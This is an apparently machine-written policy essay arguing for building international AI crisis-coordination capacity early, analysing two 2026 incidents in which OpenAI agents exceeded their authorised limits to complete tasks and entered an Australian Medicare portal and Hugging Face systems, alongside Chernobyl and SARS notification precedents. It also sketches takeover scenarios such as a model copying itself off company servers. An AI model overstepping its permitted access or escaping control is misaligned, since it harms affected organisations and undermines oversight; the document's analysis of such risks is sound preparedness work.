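# International Coordination Capacity Built Before AI Crises

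## The argument for building before a crisis

International coordination capacity is the set of people, procedures, communication links, tools and legal powers that let states act together when something goes wrong. States have long kept such capacity for nuclear accidents, epidemics and military crises, but they have only begun to build it for AI incidents, in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, theft or unexpected behaviour causes or threatens serious harm. Most public effort has gone into prevention, such as testing models before release, and into laws that oblige companies to report incidents. California's SB 53 has required such reports since January 2026 and the EU's AI Act since August 2026. As Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, both laws rest on the assumption that someone in government can contain the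 incidents companies report and repair the damage.

Some researchers and policy institutes want governments to build the missing capacity now, before anyone knows what kind of AI crisis will come, or whether one will. The idea goes back to at least 2024, when *AI Emergency Preparedness*, a study of the US federal government, took its models from counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning. People in these fields prepare without knowing the exact form or date of the threat. Sceptics reply that institutions built early will fit the wrong threat, give away secrets or make a crisis worse.

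### Four instruments and three scenarios

The proposals mostly concern four instruments. A crisis channel is a communication link between governments for urgent use, with named staff and agreed procedures. A duty officer could use it to tell a foreign counterpart that the traffic hitting their power grid comes from a runaway AI agent and is not an attack. Notification means telling another government or affected party about an incident, whether this is required or voluntary. For example, if a model were stolen from a state's leading laboratory, the state might warn the countries where the thieves may run it. In joint testing, bodies from several countries evaluate AI models with shared methods. Three national institutes might put one model through the same test of whether it helps a novice make a pathogen, then compare results. Verification means checking whether a party is keeping an agreement,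 without relying on its word. Nobody can yet do this well for AI, so the proposal is for research, for instance into chips that report how their owners use them.

The scenarios differ in speed and in who is fighting whom. In a fast takeover, AI systems gain decisive power against human wishes within days to months. A model might copy itself out of a company's servers, spread across rented computers and, within weeks, control the networks people would need to stop it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of "Robot Insurgency", an AI emergency exercise by the American research organisation RAND in which players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council. In a gradual loss of control, people and institutions lose influence to AI systems over years, without a sudden emergency. Ministries, banks and armies might hand over a few more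 decisions each year until no official can follow or reverse them. In a multipolar AI conflict, several states or other actors with powerful AI systems come into conflict. One might sabotage a rival's data centre because it fears the model being trained there, and the rival's automated defences might strike back.

### The premises

The case for building early can be set out as premises that evidence could support or undermine:

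1. Useful capacity takes longer to build than a crisis will give warning.
2. The three scenarios call for some of the same functions.
3. Early building is cheap, and governments can change later what they build now.
4. Rivals agree more easily before a crisis than during one.
5. So governments should build now.

Lead time runs from the decision to build a capacity to the day a government can use it. Warning time runs from the first recognised sign of a crisis to the last moment when action can help. In sudden crises, lead time appears to exceed warning time. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, a program that locks computers and demands payment, infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day. Some British hospital trusts shut down their own systems because central advice had not reached them early enough, according to *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a study for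 Chatham House, a London policy institute (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026).

Capacity takes far longer to build than a crisis usually allows. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, a record of a December 2025 meeting of 36 experts, says that practised staff and working relationships take years to develop, and describes response plans that nobody has tested. A crisis channel also needs someone with authority at each end, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither Washington nor Beijing has one institution clearly empowered to judge the risks of the most advanced models. Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 capabilities a government might need in an AI crisis and judged that all but one required preparation in advance. This is thin evidence, because they had listed 65 capabilities and rated none of the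 13 more than twice. The premise that time will be short also fits gradual loss of control badly, since there may be years of warning, enough to build a good deal of capacity if somebody recognises the signs.

It is plausible that the scenarios share functions at a general level, since in each of them somebody has to notice the trouble, know whom to call and have the power to act. In the same pilot, international joint action and the mobilisation of institutions ranked near the top as no-regret capabilities, which help in many scenarios and do serious harm in none. But when Mengesha and colleagues counted only capabilities that would change the outcome, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing deployed AI systems ranked first with 32 per cent. On these ratings, coordination is often useful but seldom decisive. Different scenarios can also require different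 versions of the same function. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested a set of reporting criteria on ten incidents and found that rules written around discrete events, including the EU's and California's, miss harm that accumulates across a population with no single event to report. A notification system designed for an escaped model could therefore miss a slow loss of control.

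Cost depends on the instrument. Naming a lead agency for each type of crisis, and finding out who already knows whom among laboratories, suppliers and allied regulators, takes little money. Verification would cost more. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that the chips and monitoring tools it would need do not exist at scale and may require public investment before a market appears. Reversibility also depends on the instrument, since an official can rewrite a contact list in an afternoon but would find it hard to redirect an organisation with a treaty, a budget and a permanent staff.

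The claim about rivals is the weakest of the four. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that a binding agreement is nearly impossible at present, because the United States sees no reason to constrain its industry by treaty and China cannot accept inspections that would open its models to outsiders. They think a crisis might weaken those objections. (They wrote in March 2026. Axios reported that in September the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents.) If they are right, rivals may agree more easily during or after a crisis than before it.

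Yet their cases also suggest that governments mostly respond to crises with institutions and plans that already exist. After the crash of 2008, they worked through central banks, finance ministries and the G20. No international body had jurisdiction over the WannaCry cyberattack or a procedure prepared for it, and the attack led to very little international governance. A complete draft of limits on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of gases used in refrigeration, had existed for years before states adopted them at Kigali in 2016. A handful of cases cannot establish a rule, and COVID-19 counts against this one, because the World Health Organization already existed and could not keep the response coordinated.

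The cases do support a weaker premise, that rivals can draft texts, exchange contacts and rehearse procedures before a crisis, even if they will bind themselves only after one. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), a study of two incidents with autonomous AI agents, mentions that Israeli and Jordanian responders practised together for a simulated earthquake and wrote a joint operating procedure. Rivals may also have less to negotiate than their rivalry suggests. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), regulators in China, the EU and the United States have been arriving separately at similar emergency mechanisms, including tiered responses and rapid incident reports.

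### When to build

The premises feed a decision rule. Build if

Σₛ pₛ (bₛ − hₛ) > c

where s runs over the scenarios, pₛ is the probability of scenario s, bₛ the benefit the new body would bring in it, hₛ the harm a badly fitted body would do in it, and c the cost of building and maintaining it. The scenarios have to include the one in which no crisis comes. A joint testing body can leak secrets in quiet years as well, so there b is zero and h may not be.

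Uncertainty about which crisis will come spreads the probability over more scenarios, which strengthens the case for building a body only if its benefit would exceed its harm in most of them. One scenario that the body fits badly can reverse the result. Suppose a conflict between AI-reliant states has a probability of 0.2, and a verification body would bring a benefit of 30 there against a harm of 10. That scenario adds 4 to the body's expected net benefit. If the body's findings also helped one side choose targets, raising the harm to 40, the scenario would instead subtract 2. In other scenarios, the body may bring no benefit at all. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly from cases in which it would be impossible. In the impossible cases, a body designed to regain control is worth nothing, however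 early a government founded it.

Timing matters because a coordination body is useful only once it is ready. As an illustration, if building one takes three years and the crisis is equally likely at any time in the next six, a government that starts now has a one-in-two chance of being ready before the crisis. Waiting two years lowers that chance to one in six, because the body would not be ready until the end of year five. More generally, with lead time L, delay d and a horizon of T years, the chance of being ready is (T − d − L)/T, or zero if d + L exceeds T.

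A government that waits learns more about the threat, but in this example the better-informed body would have to be more than three times as valuable, when ready, to make up for the delay. For something that takes one year to build, the chance of being ready in time is five in six if work starts now and three in six if it starts later, so the later version only has to be more than two thirds better. Starting early therefore matters more for slow projects, and quick ones can wait somewhat longer. But if the crisis comes within three years, a three-year project begun today won't be ready for it.

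The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that governments would learn enough by waiting. In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay published by Forethought, he argues that the uncertainty about when AI will transform the world is unlikely to clear until the events are upon us, and that only blunt responses will remain by then. But he also argues that the later the transformation comes, the less the world will resemble today's, and the less useful plans tailored to current companies and governments will be.

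### Mengesha's coordination gap

If the case for preparing is even moderately good, we need to explain why there has been so little preparation. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, examines AI companies' plans for what they will do as their models grow more dangerous. These policies set firm triggers for the company's own actions, such as withholding a model that lacks the required safeguards. They barely cover how companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments would coordinate once prevention has failed. The coordination gap is that these actors have no agreed path for escalating an alarm, and none of them knows what the others will do when their triggers are met.

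Mengesha's explanation is that preparedness is a public good. Its benefits reach everybody, but its costs fall on whoever delays a product or pays for staff on standby. Suppose a response team would cost 10 and be worth 3 to each of ten companies. The team is worth 30 in all, but a company that paid for it would get back only 3, so no company pays. Companies also have an incentive to keep their plans vague, because vagueness preserves their bargaining power with regulators and competitors. The risk of misfires also discourages precise triggers, which can damage credibility if they go off too often and leave harm undetected if they go off too seldom.

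He also draws on experiments in which players could pool money to avert a climate catastrophe. When they did not know the threshold for catastrophe, contributions collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate, because each came to doubt that the others would pay.

He proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. An independent panel with rotating members would write a library of scenarios. Laboratories, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a dated plan in a standard format, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry would compare the plans to find gaps and conflicts. Suppose a model has copied itself onto rented servers. The laboratory might plan to ask the cloud provider to cut the servers off, while the provider might plan to wait for a government order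 that the responsible agency has no power to issue. Comparing the plans would reveal this problem before a real incident. Drills and real incidents would then inform corrections to the library.

Good plans could earn lighter regulation, public computing time or government contracts, and a company might post a bond that it would forfeit if it failed to act when its own trigger was met. Mengesha thinks a minimum version could work with just a set of scenarios, some willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises. He expects registries to begin within single countries or between close partners because he considers global coordination unrealistic under present mistrust. He asks only that their procedures be compatible enough for the registries to join up later.

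The evidence for the diagnosis is stronger than the evidence for the remedy. The climate experiments support a registry only indirectly, because what the players lacked was knowledge of the threshold, whereas a registry would provide information about other people's plans. The minimum version of the registry is cheap largely because it leaves out the bonds and rewards that would give anyone a reason to believe the filings. Mengesha himself warns that organisations may file plans they have neither the means nor the intention to carry out.

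### The main objections

A body designed for one scenario may ossify and keep preparing for it after the threat has changed. AI systems may act faster than officials in different capitals can consult one another, in which case even a fully built body would not help. Joint testing and verification may cause capability leakage, giving a rival knowledge that makes its own AI systems more powerful or dangerous. A warning sent in good faith may escalate a crisis if the receiving government mistakes it for a threat or a trick. Governments with a working hotline or plans on file may also feel safe and put less effort into prevention.

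## Two AI incidents in 2026 and who was told

In two incidents in June and July 2026, AI models that OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was training and testing internally exceeded their authorised limits. They entered a computer system belonging to an Australian government agency and several belonging to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Neither incident seems to have done much lasting damage. Enough dates are public to work out where each warning stalled and whether better links with or between governments would have helped.

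### The Medicare breach

The agent's task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body, it entered non-public parts of a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline built from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, puts the entry at around four or five in the morning on 19 June in Canberra, when it was still 18 June in California. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

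Nobody in Australia noticed the breach. OpenAI found it only when the Hugging Face incident prompted a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. Its security team had written up the breach by 12 August, but the company waited another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI later apologised for the breach and its response. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports the company's explanation that it had wanted to investigate and give a full account. OpenAI conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

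OpenAI's email reached Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at 2.42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September. It went to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. They found it at 2.12 p.m. on Friday and began testing after the weekend whether the vulnerability it described was real. They confirmed it on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency, the same day. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

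OpenAI had offered a briefing in that first email. Yet Services Australia did not contact the company for details until 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that relays the Guardian's reporting. Ministers were not confident that they knew what the agent had been doing until a technical briefing that day, as ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) recounts. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September. (ABC News dates the breach itself to 18 July, a month later than the other accounts.)

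### Where the 97 days went

From the breach to the public announcement took 97 days. The table counts calendar days in Canberra, except for the wait in the inbox.

| Stage | Dates | Delay | Would a staffed government contact point have shortened it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal write-up | 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | No |
| Write-up to email | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | Perhaps a little |
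| Email to first reader | 10 to 11 September | 35.5 hours | Yes, to minutes |
| First reader to confirmed vulnerability | 11 to 15 September | 4 days | Partly |
| Confirmation to Prime Minister's office | 15 to 19 September | 4 days | Yes |
| Prime Minister's office to public | 19 to 24 September | 5 days | No |

Even a perfect contact point would have brought the news to the Prime Minister's office at most nine days sooner, less than a tenth of the total delay. In practice it would have saved less time, because somebody still had to check that the vulnerability existed. The 54 days resulted from a monitoring failure inside the company. OpenAI maintains that its current systems would have caught the activity and called in staff for urgent review. The 29 days resulted from a decision to finish investigating first. A known contact might have made an early, incomplete warning more likely, but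 a legal deadline would have been more reliable. The last five days were within the government's control, and the tabled messages show that staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready.

These proportions come from an incident that was over long before anyone looked for it. Suppose OpenAI's new monitoring detects the next breach within an hour and the company writes to the affected government the same day. If that government takes nine days to handle the message, as Services Australia did, those nine days will be almost the whole delay, and the agent might still be active while the email sits in the inbox. So a contact point becomes more valuable as developers get better at noticing what their models do.

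Direct contact between senior people did not get the warning through. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September, and by Marles's account Altman did not mention the breach. Altman may not have known about it, or may have thought a report was already on its way through the proper route. A crisis channel could fail in the same way if nobody has a duty to use it.

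In September, too, the missing connection was between a company and a government. A crisis channel between the US and Australian governments would have helped only if the US government had known first. OpenAI has since promised money for Australian cyber defences and a local response task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). The task force might give officials someone to call, but only at OpenAI.

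### Hugging Face found out for itself

In July, by contrast, the affected company disclosed the incident before the developer knew that its own models were responsible. OpenAI's models compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face found the intrusion and disclosed it publicly on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company noticed suspicious activity inside its own network on 19 July. It contacted Hugging Face on 20 July about replacing exposed login credentials, then worked out that the activity was connected to the intrusion and told Hugging Face the same day. OpenAI published its own account on 21 July.

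First contact therefore came nine days after the intrusion began and four days after the victim had gone public, but no more than a day after OpenAI noticed the intrusion. The company acted quickly once it knew, but it could have known earlier. An alert on 27 June led staff to unauthorised activity in the same series of tests, and they advised that the tests could continue. A second alert, on 5 July, showed that agents had taken over a piece of software on OpenAI's network. The company shut the software down, told the software's supplier about the flaw on 6 July and resumed testing on 7 July, four days before the intrusion at Hugging Face began.

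OpenAI warned a software supplier within about a day and a government after 29 days. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the supplier's flaw was new and the Medicare breach was eight weeks old when OpenAI found it. But the software industry has an established custom for reporting flaws, with known addresses and shared expectations about timing, and no comparable custom existed for telling a government that an AI agent had been inside its systems.

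Hugging Face could protect itself because it was monitoring its own network. Services Australia depended on being told about its incident, and it was told only because Hugging Face caught OpenAI's models a month later, which set off the review. This supports sharing news of incidents widely, even with people who seem unaffected, since one disclosure can prompt others to check their own logs.

### Whether one government told another

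Neither ABC News nor Smalley and Greig mention the US government warning Australia. Both accounts trace the news from OpenAI to an Australian agency and then to ministers. The lack of any mention is weak evidence that the US sent no warning, because governments often keep such messages private. The accounts also don't show whether US officials knew about the breach before Australian officials did. Both companies in the Hugging Face case are American, so there was no obvious foreign government to tell, although developers in many countries rely on the platform.

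In July, Anthropic, another American developer, revealed that its agents had compromised the infrastructure of at least three organisations. Smalley and Greig note that the company had not named them. If one of them is outside the United States, the government there may not know about the breach.

### Criteria for an international response

Governments also need a way to decide which incidents deserve another government's attention. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria, applied in order, that lead to one of three outcomes: escalation, which mobilises an international response; an alert, which passes on information or offers support; or no action. The proposal dates from April, before either breach, so the Medicare case is a fair test of it.

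Assessors start with two gateway filters. They first ask whether AI was a causal factor and how confident they are in that answer. If confidence is low, they keep the case open while they investigate. They then ask whether the system belongs to an excluded field. Gomez and colleagues exclude no fields, although in their trials they discarded a case about military targeting because it was military. The Medicare breach easily passes both filters.

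Next come three immediate triggers, any of which leads to escalation before anyone has confirmed harm:

- A model has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Somebody has taken the weights of a dangerous model (the numbers that make it work) and nobody has confirmed that they are contained.
- The developer lacks a confirmed ability to intervene in a system, correct it or shut it down.

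Only the last criterion could apply to the Medicare agent, and whether it does depends on how one reads it. The criterion does not clearly cover a developer that cannot use its off switch because it does not know its agent has left its limits. OpenAI could presumably have stopped the agent at any moment in June had it known what the agent was doing, and by August the run was over. Most assessors would probably answer that OpenAI had kept control.

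Assessors then check whether the incident shares a root cause with another inside a set period and, if it does, add the harms together. The period is about 30 days for a shared technical cause, 60 for a similar pattern of use and 90 for similar behaviour in different models. The intrusion at Hugging Face began 22 days after the Medicare breach. The two plausibly form a cluster, because they came from the same developer and both involved an agent that went past its limits to finish a task.

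The severity scale has five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, and an incident escalates if any type of harm reaches level 4, "severe". The Medicare agent copied material that Marles called "not particularly sensitive" and that the government has since made public, which suggests level 1 or 2. At Hugging Face, agents obtained some internal data and private code. The two incidents probably stay below level 4, even when combined.

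An incident meets the cross-border test for escalation if it has done confirmed harm in two or more jurisdictions, or if the harm is still spreading across a border and either containing it requires action abroad or the damage is irreversible. The Medicare breach alone does not qualify, because it did harm in one country and had stopped. It does qualify if it is treated as a cluster with the Hugging Face incident, because together they did harm in Australia and the United States. Gomez and colleagues specify that a cluster's harms count together on the severity scale, but they do not settle whether its locations count together for the cross-border test.

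If the cluster does not count, two criteria remain. The first covers irreversible harm in one country that has consequences in others, which does not seem to apply here. The second, for near misses, produces an alert if an incident came close to severe harm and the same failure could occur at other developers or in other countries. Anthropic's disclosures suggest that the failure could occur elsewhere. Whether the agent came close to severe harm is a matter of judgement, because it never reached patient records and nobody has published how near it was to any.

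So the same facts can lead to escalation, an alert or no action, depending on two or three interpretations. My best guess is an alert, which seems about right for a breach that did little harm but revealed a fault likely to recur. Gomez and colleagues also chose an alert for the two most similar of their ten trial cases, an exposed database on a platform for AI agents and an agent that publicly defamed a software maintainer. They escalated five of the other cases and discarded three.

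Someone also has to apply the criteria. From 12 August to 10 September only OpenAI had the facts, and it had reasons to prefer a mild interpretation of them. For example, it decided that the agent's activity at the Institute of Health and Welfare fell below its threshold for disclosure because the activity "seemed consistent with public access". Gomez and colleagues do not specify which institution should receive an escalated case or what it should do.

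If the criteria were so sensitive that every unauthorised access produced an international notice, duty officers would soon have the same problem as Services Australia, where an important message sat among many routine ones. A notice may also describe a weakness that nobody has fixed yet, as OpenAI's email did, and sending it to many governments would tell all of them how to get in.

### What developers must report, and to whom

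The EU, California and New York have each written reporting rules for the most advanced models.

| | What developers report | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU (AI Act and its code of practice) | Serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights law | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for most others |
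| California (SB 53) | "Critical safety incidents" | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York (RAISE Act, from 2027) | Safety incidents, on a model close to California's | The state, which is setting up an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred |

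The EU's deadlines come from the code of practice, which developers sign voluntarily. The Act itself requires reports on the most capable general-purpose models "without undue delay".

OpenAI's silence in August probably broke none of these rules. California requires developers to report theft of a model's weights or loss of control only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. They must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, which means death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over a billion dollars of damage. Finally, they must report a model that deceives its own developer to get round controls, if the way it does so shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nothing published about the Medicare agent clearly fits any of these categories. New York's law was not yet in force. The EU's rules mainly cover systems that are on the European market or affect people there,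 and this was an internal research agent in an Australian portal.

If the Medicare breach had been reportable, counting from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report it to New York within 72 hours, by 15 August, and to California within 15 days, by 27 August, two weeks before its email. But those reports would have gone to state governments. California's SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services to pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after weighing trade secrets and national security. It does not mention foreign governments. Federal officials could have told the Australian government, but SB 53 would not have required them to, and they might have hesitated to embarrass an American company or reveal what its unreleased models can do.

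A domestic reporting law is meant to protect the people of the place that passed it, so its thresholds and list of recipients leave foreigners out. An affected country can try to fill the gap with its own law. Australia's government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, and it could require foreign developers to report breaches of Australian systems directly to Canberra, so that the reports would not have to go through California. OpenAI would probably comply, since it has already admitted to an Australian inquiry that its first responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). A small country with few customers and no inquiry that could summon executives would have less leverage. It would depend on the developer's home government to pass the warning on. States have promised to do this for nuclear accidents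 and disease outbreaks, but not for AI incidents.

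## Notification duties written after Chernobyl and SARS

States accepted notification duties in two agreements, the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident and the International Health Regulations, which took their present form in 2005. Each followed an emergency, Chernobyl and then SARS, that a government had at first kept from its neighbours. Later accidents and outbreaks have tested both agreements.

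### How Sweden found out about Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on Saturday 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government warned nobody abroad. On Monday morning, radiation monitors at the gate of Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear power station, sounded an alarm as employees were leaving after walking across open ground. Managers found nothing wrong in the reactor buildings but evacuated everyone they could spare.

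The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) gives a timeline of Sweden's response. The institute heard about the radiation at Forsmark at around 10 a.m. and convened its emergency task force half an hour later. Laboratories in Finland and Denmark confirmed that radiation had risen there too. At 12.15 the news reached Sweden's defence research institute, which ran a network of air filters designed to detect nuclear weapons tests. The mix of radioactive substances in the latest Stockholm filter pointed to a reactor accident, and wind data indicated that the air had come from the Soviet Union. By about 1 p.m. the Swedes had a list of five possible sites, including Chernobyl.

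So equipment built for one threat identified another within three hours, which is a reason to build early. But equipment helps only if someone checks its readings. Some of Sweden's permanent radiation stations had recorded a rise on Sunday, but staff did not start collecting their data systematically until Monday.

When the Scandinavian governments asked Moscow for an explanation, Soviet officials denied for six hours that anything had happened, according to Time. At 9 p.m., almost 68 hours after the explosion, a Moscow television newsreader read a four-sentence statement that an accident had damaged a reactor and that the government was dealing with it. The statement did not give the time or cause of the accident or the amount of radiation released. UPI (1986) reported that Western diplomats had so little information that they tried to infer the death toll from the wording.

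### A treaty in five months

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for civil nuclear energy, asked government experts to draft two conventions, one on notification and one on emergency assistance. Experts from 62 countries produced both drafts within five weeks, according to Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions*. The IAEA's members adopted them on 26 September, exactly five months after the Chernobyl explosion. The notification convention came into force a month later because it needed the consent of only three states.

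The five weeks understate the lead time, because about four years of preparation came before the negotiation. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States, some governments wanted a binding treaty. Experts who met in 1982 thought a treaty would take too long and recommended voluntary guidelines as a first step. The results included the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985), which the negotiators used as working material in 1986. Governments agreed to binding rules only after the Chernobyl disaster.

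The Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) reproduces the text. The duty to notify applies when three conditions hold:

- An accident involves a listed facility or activity, such as a reactor, a fuel plant, a waste store or a shipment of nuclear fuel.
- Radioactive material escapes or is likely to escape.
- The material has crossed or may cross a border, and the release "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

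The state must then "forthwith" tell the IAEA and any country that may be affected what happened, when and where. It must follow up promptly with whatever it knows about the cause, the size and make-up of the release, the weather, the results of monitoring, the protective measures it has taken and how the release will probably develop. Each state must also name a contact point that is available at all times. (OpenAI's warning about the Medicare breach reached no such contact point.)

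The third condition is the weak one, because the state that had the accident decides whether it holds. The legal scholar Norbert Pelzer, in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006), calls the result "obligations for the willing only". The Soviet Union maintained in 1986 that the release would not harm other countries. Pelzer thinks that if the convention had already existed, the Soviet Union would probably have stayed silent and still complied with it.

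States limited their obligations in other ways. The IAEA Bulletin (1998) notes that the notification duty excludes accidents with nuclear weapons and weapons tests, though states may report these voluntarily. A state can also opt out of binding dispute settlement when it joins. The draft of the companion convention obliged a country to use its "best endeavours" to help when asked, but the final version requires only a prompt answer.

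Pelzer still counts the notification convention as progress, because the earlier law was even vaguer. Much of the convention's value may come from the working arrangements that developed around it. The IAEA runs a 24-hour centre that also handles emergencies outside the convention's scope, including deliberate acts. It also holds exercises with member states, and in May 2005 they practised exchanging information about a simulated accident at Romania's Cernavoda power station.

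### Fukushima and the ruthenium cloud

The Fukushima meltdowns in March 2011 were an easy test of the basic duty to notify, because Japan could hardly have hidden an accident that the world was watching on television. Japan reported the emergency to the IAEA on the day of the earthquake, but the information that followed was less satisfactory. Japan rated the accident at level 5 on the seven-level international scale for several weeks before raising it to 7 on 12 April. That month the plant's operator released more than 10,000 tonnes of slightly contaminated water into the sea, and South Korea complained that it had not been consulted. The convention left Japan to judge whether such dilute contamination could matter to other countries.

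During the 2011 Fukushima accident, the IAEA had little authority to publish its own forecasts of how the accident might develop, so it mostly passed on what Japan told it. Its members agreed that September that it should provide such analysis in future.

In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance found in spent nuclear fuel. The IAEA asked governments whether they knew of an accident that could explain it, and none reported one. French and German calculations suggested the source was in the southern Urals, where Russia's Mayak plant reprocesses spent fuel. Russia's weather service had measured raised levels nearby, but the state nuclear company, Rosatom, denied that Mayak was the source, and no state has accepted responsibility.

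The cloud was harmless at the concentrations that reached the rest of Europe, so whoever released it could argue that the release had no safety significance for another state and that there was no duty to notify. Yet French experts thought a release of that size in France would have required measures to protect people within a few kilometres. Foreign governments had good reason to want to know what had gone wrong at a plant capable of such an accident. The convention covers dangerous releases but does not clearly cover near misses that reveal a dangerous fault.

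### The health regulations after SARS

The disease rules had a different gap, because the International Health Regulations in force in 2002 required states to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. When SARS, a new and often fatal respiratory illness, appeared in the Chinese province of Guangdong that November, China had no clear duty under the regulations to report it. China reported the outbreak to the World Health Organization (WHO) the following February, after WHO had asked about rumours. The disease eventually infected about 8,000 people and killed nearly 800.

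In 1995, WHO's members agreed to revise the regulations, but the work moved slowly. After SARS they finished it in two years, adopting the new text in May 2005. It came into force in 2007 and binds 196 parties. As with Chernobyl, the emergency gave governments the political will to finish work they had already begun.

The new regulations replaced the short list of diseases with a decision instrument, set out in Annex 2. A single case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new type of human influenza is always notifiable. For other events, health officials answer four questions:

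1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. National authorities should assess reports of urgent events within 48 hours. After notifying, the state must keep sending details such as laboratory results, case numbers and deaths.

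This design handles unknown threats better than a list does, and the AI escalation criteria proposed by Gomez and colleagues follow a similar logic. The design also shares the nuclear convention's weakness, because the affected state answers the questions. The regulations partly compensate by letting WHO act on unofficial reports, including news stories and messages from doctors. WHO must first ask the state to verify such a report, and the state has 24 hours to give at least an initial reply. If the state refuses to cooperate and the risk is large enough, WHO may share what it knows with other governments.

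| | Nuclear convention | Health regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A release that may cross a border and affect safety there | Two yeses out of four, or one of four named diseases |
| Deadline | "Forthwith" | 24 hours after assessment |
| Who judges | The state that had the accident | The state that has the outbreak |
| Unofficial reports | No procedure | WHO may use them and ask for verification |
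| Penalty for silence | None | None |

### The first weeks of COVID-19

On 31 December 2019, the health commission in Wuhan, China, published a notice about 27 cases of pneumonia of unknown cause, seven of them severe. An unexplained cluster with that many severe cases plausibly met the first two criteria. WHO learned of the cluster that day from the commission's website and from an online service that circulates outbreak reports. It asked China for verification on 1 January and received information on 3 January, later than the 24-hour rule allows.

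The provision on unofficial reports therefore worked, and the first alert reached WHO quickly once the notice was public. Delays in sharing information missing from that alert were more damaging. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus's genome in the first days of January, but the sequence became public only when a team of scientists released it on 11 January. Chinese officials did not publicly confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January. Police in Wuhan had reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues. The regulations gave WHO no right to send inspectors or demand laboratory records.

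Better information did not lead straight to action either. WHO's emergency committee was divided when it met on 22 and 23 January, and WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January. The independent panel that reviewed the response concluded in 2021 that many governments then wasted February waiting to see what would happen. A notification duty can help other governments learn of a threat sooner, but they may still waste the time they gain.

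States amended the regulations in June 2024. The amendments created a higher level of alert called a "pandemic emergency", required each state to name an authority to coordinate implementation, and set up a committee to help states comply. The committee cannot punish anyone. The affected state still makes the first assessment. The amendments took effect in September 2025 for states that had not rejected them. The United States rejected them in July 2025 and left WHO in January 2026. A separate Pandemic Agreement, adopted in May 2025, contains few firm commitments. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that its provisions on fair access to vaccines and on funding are missing or non-binding.

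### Why states stay silent

A government that reports an accident or outbreak may immediately be blamed at home and abroad, and other countries may stop buying its goods or admitting its travellers. When South African scientists announced the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, many governments banned flights from southern Africa within days. Under the fourth question in Annex 2, the risk of such restrictions is a reason to notify, although notifying often causes them.

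Uncertainty makes silence easier to justify. Early on, officials seldom know whether an event is serious, and a false alarm does nearly as much damage as a true one. They can wait for another test without deciding to conceal anything. OpenAI gave a similar reason for its delay over the Medicare breach.

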